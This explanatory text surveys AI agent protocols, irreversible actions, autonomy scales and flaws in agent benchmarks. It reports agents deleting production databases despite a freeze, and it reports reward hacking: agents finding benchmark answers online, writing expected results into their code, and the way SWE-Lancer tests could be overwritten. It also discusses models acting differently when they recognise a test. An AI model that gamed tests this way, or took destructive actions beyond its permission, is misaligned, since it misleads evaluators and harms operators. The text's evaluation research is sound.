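The best-known standard of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A service runs an MCP server, a program that offers its tools. The scaffold gets a list of the tools' names, descriptions and schemas from the server, and sends a call in the standard format whenever the model requests one. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Developers' machines download such packages automatically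 and repeatedly, so this doesn't mean half a billion users.

The July version dropped sessions, so a server no longer has to keep track of each client between calls. If an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server gives it a basket number, and the model must include that number in every later call. This makes large services easier to run, but it adds an argument that the model could get wrong. The new version also changed how a tool asks the user a question during a call. Previously, the server had to keep a connection open while it waited for the answer. Now it returns the question, and the scaffold repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company whose server keeps no sessions, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

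MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it. To help scaffolds decide when to ask for approval, a server can label each tool with hints about whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating it is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool with no labels counts as risky on every point. According to a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these labels are hints, not guarantees. A server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so anyone who needs certainty has to block the action by other means, such as cutting off network access.

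Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard for connecting agents with one another. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Its first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. Huawei uses the standard to let Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, pass long jobs to agents inside individual apps.

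Delegation also happens within a single product, where a main agent splits up a job and gives the pieces to other agents. In both cases, the delegating agent treats the other much like a tool, sending it a description of the task and receiving a report. The supplier's agent might ask a warehouse agent how many chairs the hotel returned and be told 60. If the warehouse agent also saw that the supplier had already credited 15 of them, but left this out because nobody asked, the supplier's agent will credit those 15 twice.

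A2A does not help with this, since it leaves out what the second agent does internally, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in a walk-through of one delegated task. The cards can carry a digital signature, which proves who published the card but not that the work is right. Text from another agent, like any text a tool returns, may also contain instructions that somebody planted.

### Actions that cannot be undone

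The shopping agent in the ReAct experiments could not buy anything, because Yao and colleagues had not given it access to dangerous actions. The worst a mistake could do was lower its score, but the same mistake on a real site would have cost somebody money.

Granados describes a model without tools, which suggests steps for the user to carry out. This is slow, but the user reads each step first and may notice a bad one. When the model has tools, the scaffold can carry out a bad step before anyone has read it. This matters even if the model is just as accurate. If it gets one call in a hundred wrong, 1,000 calls would produce ten wasted reads if they read files, but ten wrong payments if they send money.

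Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own record from the state of the world. Software can always cut the record back to an earlier point, but whether it can restore the world depends on which actions the agent took. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for abandoning a bad approach and returning to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. That suits a closed test environment, but resetting the agent's record doesn't retract an email that has already reached a customer.

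Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent or its user must already have the right to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A log of what happened may meet only the first condition, and no backup can meet the third once a message has been sent.

They also sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by how hard a successful call is to undo. The lowest class, for calls that change nothing, holds 62.1% of the tools. The highest, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, holds 21.5%. The three classes in between cover changes that people can reverse exactly, changes they can repair except for a small difference the user accepts, and more destructive changes. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with help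 from an AI system, 75 matched the review and 67 had understated how hard the call was to undo. The percentages are also shares of tools, not calls, and an agent may use a few tools far more than the rest.

Even restoring the exact earlier state can erase other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and somebody else then added to it. Putting back the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's addition. A method that merged the two versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead when they overlapped. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

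A scaffold can try to judge whether a call can be undone before running it. *POLAR* (2026) looks for actions that would reverse or compensate for the proposed one and scores the call from 0 to 1. If a true inverse exists, the call gets a preset weight w. If an action can only compensate, the call gets w(1 − l), where l represents what is lost, so with w = 1 and l = 0.3 the score is 0.7. A call with effects outside the system gets 0. The scaffold then refuses calls that score below a threshold. The method depends on someone correctly describing what each tool does and what would undo it.

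An accident in July 2025 shows what can happen without such a barrier. According to Fortune (2025), an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was meant to prevent changes, but the agent was still able to delete data.

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A single call to the company's cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The company eventually recovered its data, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports. By then its service had been down for more than 30 hours, and some of its customers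 had been unable to do business.

Little research addresses how to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offered any way to do so. Some of those only correct the agent's stored memory, so fewer than 27 can reverse an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. A system must also record what each action changes, or it can't later undo even the reversible changes.

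## How an agent's autonomy is graded and limited

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, so people have to decide beforehand which actions it may take without their involvement. An agent's *autonomy* is how far people let it act on its own, which is different from its ability. A new accountant may be competent to approve a £50,000 payment and still need a manager's signature.

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy since 2025, many modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scales look alike but measure different things, so an agent can rank high on one and low on another.

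### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's ability, they imagine an agent with the same model, tools and computer receiving the same request at each level, which is to find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

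| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, offers to complete lines of code | Plans the work and carries it out |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads and summarises reports, mentions an article it can't open | Edits the plan, analyses the data, takes over whenever necessary |
| L3, consultant | Plans and does the research, asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
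| L4, approver | Works without feedback on its plan, asks for logins and for approval of the report's format | Supplies what is missing and says yes or no |
| L5, observer | Finds the data, analyses it and writes the full report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

L3 and L4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. At L3, it might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas at L4 it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to confirm that choice.

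A weak agent can have a lot of autonomy on this scale. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator as a tool but processes calculations all day without supervision. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps stopping for feedback has less autonomy.

Real products seldom stay at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products and placed ChatGPT Agent between L2 and L4. HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, ranges from L1 to L3 while an agent is being designed and reaches L5 once the agent runs automatically. Four of the 30 products, including Breeze, had no documented way to stop an agent, although even L5 is supposed to include an off-switch. The researchers relied mainly on public information, so these products may have an off-switch that the companies haven't described.

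Feng and colleagues also propose a test to find an agent's level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate T, it counts as L5. Otherwise a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it reaches T. The test doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy as a design choice. If developers installed a better model and left every approval rule unchanged, the agent might need less help and move up a level. It could also move down a level if evaluators raised T.

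### Autonomy as one dimension among four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0, where a system can act only as the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. They treat autonomy as one of four dimensions that matter for governing agents.

*Efficacy* combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent with limited control of the physical world scores E.3, the same as one with almost complete control of a simulation. *Goal complexity* is lowest when an agent can pursue a single goal directly, higher when it must break goals into many competing parts, and highest when it generates its own goals. One rough measure of this complexity is how long comparable tasks take people, which is the idea behind an agent's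 time horizon. *Generality* is the range of tasks an agent can handle, from one game to everything people do with their minds.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
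| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes can do more harm, since AlphaGo can at worst lose a game of Go. A single autonomy score would not show this difference.

The efficacy scale fits software agents less well. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that transfers money or deletes a live database fits neither of the last two categories, because it doesn't handle physical objects and needs no person to carry out the action.

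Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced official guidance on AI agents in January 2026, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to IMDA, the agency that developed the guidance, the risk from an agent's actions depends on their scope and on whether anyone can reverse them, as well as on the agent's autonomy.

### Grading the code without running the agent

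In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by reading its scaffold, which is cheaper than running the agent and can't cause an accident. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, free software for making agents.

Three researchers gave each application a low, middle or high grade on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and how well its environment contains them. The other three concern oversight: whether the agent's interactions follow a fixed order or have a limit, whether it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Many of the grades depend on settings. In AutoGen, for example, `human_input_mode` can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. With NEVER, the agent doesn't wait for a person once it has started, so it gets the high autonomy grade.

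Eight of the ten applications got the high grade for actions, usually because they could run any code the model wrote. Seven got it for not consulting a person. To check their grading, the researchers calculated how often they agreed beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Overall κ was 0.64, which is fairly good, but it fell to 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or other software, which makes it hard to tell from the code everything an agent can do.

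Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when an agent runs, such as adapting to a user's replies or changing its environment in a way that affects its later choices. The setting for human involvement can be misleading too, since one agent may talk to the user while several others work unseen. The setting also doesn't show whether people approve the right things. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They suggest that the answer may depend on what the actions are.

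### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade an agent's ability and autonomy on separate scales. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which needed a way to decide how much autonomy to give each of its agents.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
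| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results | Carry out a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice that people then act on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task someone has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Work out how to reach an open-ended goal | Act without step-by-step approval, within goals and limits set beforehand |
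| 5 | Run an entire operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions within a general policy, without routine intervention |

Reviewers first assess an agent's capability level, which its permission level cannot exceed. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a new design.

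One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each agent in it is at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4. The company allows it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues also justify A3 by saying that repairs are reversible. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the damage, and they acknowledge that a bad repair can lower data quality silently.

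Another system helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can undo the mistake of installing equipment of the wrong size down a well.

These cases show that a company can apply the two scales, but not that doing so makes agents safer, because Zheng and colleagues don't report how many errors the restrictions prevented. Their maximum of A1 for anything at C1 is also questionable, since people reasonably let a thermostat run unattended even though it has very little capability. Zheng and colleagues themselves accept that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope.

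How much autonomy a robot is allowed also depends on where it works. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that a robot able to work alone in a warehouse doesn't automatically earn the same freedom in a care home. Under its rules, a robot needs more supervised hours and fewer human interventions before it can move to a higher level of autonomy.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from permission to complete it alone. For example, an agent could propose a payment at A1, make it after approval at A2, and make it alone within set limits at A3. At A4 it could also delegate limited authority to other agents. At ExxonMobil, by contrast, "A3" means supervised action.

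### One agent with several grades

Two more scales are important for the debate about full autonomy. One is in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It grades agents on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks a branch, chooses a tool, or decides whether to continue. At the top level, which the paper calls a fully autonomous agent, the model writes and runs new code.

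*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from 1990. A level 1 system achieves objectives that others set, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper defines full autonomy as level 3 without responsible human oversight.

Suppose the furniture supplier's invoice agent starts work whenever a complaint arrives. It writes short programs to add up invoices and runs them in a container, an isolated space that protects the rest of the computer. It can issue credits of up to £500, while the payment software holds larger ones for a clerk. The definitions would give it roughly these grades:

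| What the scale measures | With the clerk | Without the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's role | L4 | L5 |
| Independence from the person in charge | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Human involvement, according to the scaffold's settings | High autonomy | High autonomy |
| Capability | C4 | C4 |
| Permission | A3 | A4 |
| The model's control of the program | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Who sets the objectives | Level 2 of 3 | Level 2 of 3 |

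Removing the clerk would matter a great deal to the supplier, but it would change only three of the seven grades. The scaffold's setting is NEVER with or without the clerk, because the clerk gives approval in the payment software. A law against "fully autonomous" agents would ban this one even with the clerk if it used Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but would not ban it even without the clerk if it used Adewumi and colleagues' scale.

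### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. As agents move up the scale, people give up control over what the agents do.
2. The models inside agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and their errors can build up over several steps.
3. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to them, especially to their safety, privacy and security.
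4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance.

Loss of control is part of how the scale is defined, and the unreliability of models is well documented, but the claim that risk rises with autonomy needs more evidence. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, then judged how greater autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and trust. Their review identifies ways that harm could happen, such as an agent emptying a bank account it has access to, but it doesn't measure how much more often harm happens at each level.

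The top level of autonomy, at which an agent writes its own code, deserves separate treatment because such an agent might create a security breach that nobody foresaw. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders.

The paper's weakest premise is that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Its own review suggests that more autonomous agents could give more help and find more relevant information. Supporting the premise would require evidence that semi-autonomous agents can provide nearly all of these benefits, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

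They also draw a lesson from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The case supports keeping people in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic. But those people had other evidence and enough time to check it, which a clerk approving an agent's hundredth request may not have.

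The argument also depends on the definition of full autonomy. The scale requires only that the model create and run new code. By that standard, ordinary coding agents are fully autonomous, even if a programmer approves each command. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues describe systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The argument is much stronger against these systems, but far fewer agents fit that description.

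### Replies to the argument

Mitchell and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of degree and propose a scale for it. But if risk rises gradually with autonomy, a ban that applies only at the top of the scale needs a special justification. An agent that writes code inside a sealed simulation may be far less dangerous than one that can't write code but can send payments.

Others would allow exceptions for this reason. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where the agents' actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited, and it is reliably aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want. These conditions are strict, so the disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues is narrower than it appears.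 Still, the disagreement suggests that rules should consider an agent's autonomy and its possible impact together.

Another reply is that people can limit an agent's permissions without limiting its ability. ExxonMobil, for example, has built a C4 system and runs it at A3. If this works, the case against full autonomy is only a case against giving agents certain permissions, and developers can keep making them more capable.

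An agent's limits can fail, as the freeze did in the Replit accident. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions relies on the agent following them, so software outside the model has to enforce it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent might even create a process that gets around such a barrier. Permissions are also easy to change. Zheng and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a company can give an agent more freedom as its confidence in the agent grows, or withdraw that freedom. But a company in a hurry can raise the level of autonomy just as easily, and a more capable agent could then do more damage.

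Some tasks lose their value if people have to approve every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone spends 100 minutes on approvals alone. A passenger can't approve each turn of a driverless car's wheel. Approval can also become a formality when users stop paying attention, and Feng and colleagues suggest that people may even make results worse when the information is too complex for them to understand. Some users approve fewer steps as they gain experience, though they interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

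Adewumi and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people are a bottleneck and removing them would speed up progress. They reply that this would leave people redundant and without a sense of value. That is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't address the concern that waiting for their approval slows progress.

People can control an agent without approving every step. Mitchell and colleagues ask for clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent, both of which still allow it to work alone for long periods. Waymo's cars make their own driving decisions while people monitor them remotely and help in unusual cases. The supplier could likewise let its agent search records freely and require approval only for large credits.

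This works less well when harm happens faster than anyone can respond, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. People can still set limits in advance and keep a way to stop the agent.

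## How agents are tested and why scores can mislead

To set sensible limits on an agent, people need to know how often it goes wrong, and most published figures on that come from benchmarks. A score depends on how the benchmark works as well as on the agent, so an agent that scores 70% won't necessarily handle 70% of a company's own work.

Suppose the furniture supplier builds a benchmark from 100 old invoice disputes to compare agents. Like any agent benchmark, it has five parts, and a fault in any of them can change the score.

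| Part | In the supplier's benchmark | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out what the hotel owes | The agent can guess the answer, or the record it needs is missing |
| Environment | Copies of the order, delivery and returns databases | A leftover file contains the answer, or a search page has stopped working |
| Scaffold | Software that offers the search tools and runs the calls | A clumsy search tool makes a good model look weak |
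| Budget | At most 30 rounds and $2 per dispute | The run ends before a slow but careful agent has finished |
| Scorer | A program that compares the agent's credit with the clerk's | It rejects "4800 pounds", or accepts a reply that lists every possible sum |

### Faulty tasks, environments and scorers

Faults like these are common in well-known benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular ones for *task validity*, meaning an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and *outcome validity*, meaning the scorer passes a run if and only if the agent has completed the task. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. The developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmark's design.

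One of the worst errors was in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. The scorer counts such a task as a success if the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns an empty reply to every customer therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

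SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has an even larger flaw. Its tests sit in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent. An agent can list and overwrite the files in the archive without the password. It could replace each test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

These two results show how many unearned points an agent could get, but not how many any published agent did get. Two other findings come closer to measuring real errors. KernelBench tests agents on writing small, fast programs for graphics chips. It runs the programs on random numbers but doesn't vary the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an earlier AI system had written and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. OSWorld, which tests agents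 on ordinary computer tasks, produced a score that was too low. Some of its tasks use live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. As a result, the agent UI-TARS scored 28 points too low on that section.

Zhu and colleagues also repaired a benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess about hidden data is right, then uses the presence or absence of a delay to tell whether the guess was right. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query. This fault alone had raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

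How much a scorer's mistakes matter depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of the tasks, and the scorer rejects a share r of good results and accepts a share f of bad ones. The reported score is then

S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

If a scorer wrongly rejects 10% of completed tasks and wrongly accepts 10% of failed ones, an agent that completes 5% of the tasks scores 14%, and one that completes 95% scores 86%. The weak agent gains because it fails most tasks and the scorer accepts some of those failures, while the strong agent loses credit for some tasks it completed. These errors shrink the gap between the two agents from 90 percentage points to 72.

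Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for developers. One item is to write a program that solves each task automatically, which proves that the task is possible. Another is to investigate odd patterns, such as agents repeatedly failing an easy task, which may mean the task is broken, or succeeding only on hard tasks, which may mean they have found a shortcut.

### The effect of scaffolds and budgets

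Even when the tasks and scorer are sound, a model's score depends on its budget and, as the SWE-agent experiments showed, on its scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Spreading them over hundreds of rented machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

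Kapoor and colleagues tried two scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Anthropic's Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models for reasons unrelated to their general ability. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold differed, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the extra cost.

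Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark also usually scored higher on it than a general-purpose scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues built. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of a software benchmark. The general scaffold was usually cheaper. A company whose work doesn't resemble any benchmark will probably have to start with something like the general scaffold, so it may not be able to match the best published scores.

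The leaderboard plots a *Pareto frontier*, a line showing the agents with the best accuracy for a given cost. The most expensive run was on this frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, was on it in seven. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. These rankings change as companies change their prices. OpenAI has cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since releasing it.

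Kapoor and colleagues found that increasing a model's *reasoning effort*, the amount of text it may write to itself before acting, did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But the "high" setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which is not much for a hard problem. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about how much current models gain from reasoning for longer.

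Lassiter and Bent object that the leaderboard's benchmarks measure specific abilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the broader traits that make a system an agent. Their objection limits what the leaderboard can show about agents in general, but it doesn't affect the finding that the scaffold and the budget can change the rankings.

### What the logs show

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the full records of runs on several benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of its results by hand. This revealed some of the most important findings on the leaderboard, which scores alone would not have shown.

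In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On scientific coding tasks, other agents wrote plausible results into their programs to pass the tests. Agents also made mistakes that would have been harmful in real use, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. A typical web benchmark gives the same score, zero, to an agent that leaks a customer's card number and one that admits it can't find the answer.

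Caution can lower an agent's score, even though a business might well prefer a cautious agent. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because it wasn't sure the information was enough, while other agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns.

The logs also showed faults in the test setup. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though some of those agents would have failed anyway. On τ-bench, one scaffold came with worked examples for the model to imitate, and these included actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

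### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report an average success rate. Suppose an agent tries one invoice dispute eight times and settles it correctly six times, an average of 75%. If someone picks k of the n recorded runs at random, and c of the n succeeded, the chance that all k succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For c = 6, n = 8 and k = 4, this is 15/70, or 21%. The chance that at least one of the four succeeded is 100%, because there are only two failures to pick. A developer could therefore describe the same eight runs as 75%, 21% or 100% success.

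Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power gives 32% instead of 21%. This method overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

The relevant score depends on the job. If an agent is looking for a mathematical proof and a program can check each attempt, one success in four is enough. An agent that handles customers' invoice complaints has no such checker and gets only one attempt at each, so the supplier needs it to succeed every time.

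The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents might both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task half the time. The first has a 50% chance of completing a randomly chosen task four times in a row, compared with 6% for the second. The first is also much easier to use, since people can learn which tasks not to give it.

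*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference directly. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs, and the results are averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. The agent with six successes in eight gets 0.25. Because an agent that fails every task also gets 1, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

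This is one of twelve metrics, which the paper groups under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Property | How to test it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat the same task | How much the outcomes, actions and costs vary |
| Robustness | Make tools fail, reorder the data or reword the request | Accuracy afterwards divided by accuracy before |
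| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is | Whether it succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| Safety | Look for broken rules, such as exposing personal data | How often the agent breaks them, and how much harm this does |

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little. Models from all the leading companies had similar results. Consistency and predictability needed the most work.

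The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. The paper's separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity, where a medium-severity violation counts as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a medium-severity violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. If the high-severity violation is deleting the supplier's database, the supplier would much prefer the first agent. To tell the two apart, it would have to look at how often each kind of violation happens.

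### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark can also lose its value as models improve. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from the larger collection that Yang and colleagues used to test SWE-agent. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after people checked the tasks, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

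The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. For instance, a test might require a particular function name that isn't in the problem report.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks had tests of this kind. An agent that failed all of those tasks and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best models already scored close to that, so a further rise might have been weak evidence of greater skill.

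OpenAI's second reason was *contamination*, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. The tasks come from public software projects, where anyone can read the reports and the fixes. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the exam questions and answers in advance.

The two faults push the score in opposite directions, but together they can make the benchmark rank a model that remembers the original fix above one that works out its own correct solution. The first model may reproduce the exact details that an overly strict test requires, while the second fails for lacking them.

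Some of the benchmark's tests were also too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. They report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong, because many agents had almost the same score and small corrections changed their order.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, but others still run the older benchmark with a warning attached. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses the 484 tasks that work on its own computers. Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026, so anyone comparing earlier and later scores has to allow for the change.

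Epoch AI reviews other benchmarks in the same way. In October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and it could not find enough information to rate four more, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Runs that pass without doing the work

Some false successes are due only to flawed scoring. An agent may believe that its faulty program works, and a weak test may pass it. Others come from *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agents that looked up the AssistantBench answers did this, as did those that wrote expected results into their programs. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where a program could read them instead of calculating them.

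Both kinds raise f in the scoring formula. A test that misses a certain rare error will probably keep missing about the same share of such errors, while a shortcut can spread from a few runs to nearly all of them once an agent has learned to look for it. A new model's higher score may therefore mean that it is better at the task or that it is better at finding the gap in the test.

The only sure way to tell whether a pass is genuine is to look at how the agent got its result, and evaluators can do this for a sample. Suppose an agent scores 60%, and a reviewer reads 50 of its passing runs and finds that five were false. The best estimate of its true score is 54%. But with only 50 runs checked, the share of false passes could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which puts the true score between about 47% and 57%. The difference between two leading models is often smaller than that range.

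### When a model recognises a test

An agent that searches for a benchmark's answers online has usually worked out that its task belongs to a benchmark. Models can also write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Invented company names, round numbers and a database with only six customers make a test easy to recognize.

This matters most for tests of conduct. Suppose the supplier runs its agent 100 times on fake disputes to see whether it ever issues a credit without permission. In 40 runs, the model writes that it is probably in a test, and it never breaks the rule in those runs. It breaks the rule in six of the other 60. The overall rate is 6%, but if the model behaves in real use as it did in those 60 runs, the supplier should expect a rate of 10%.

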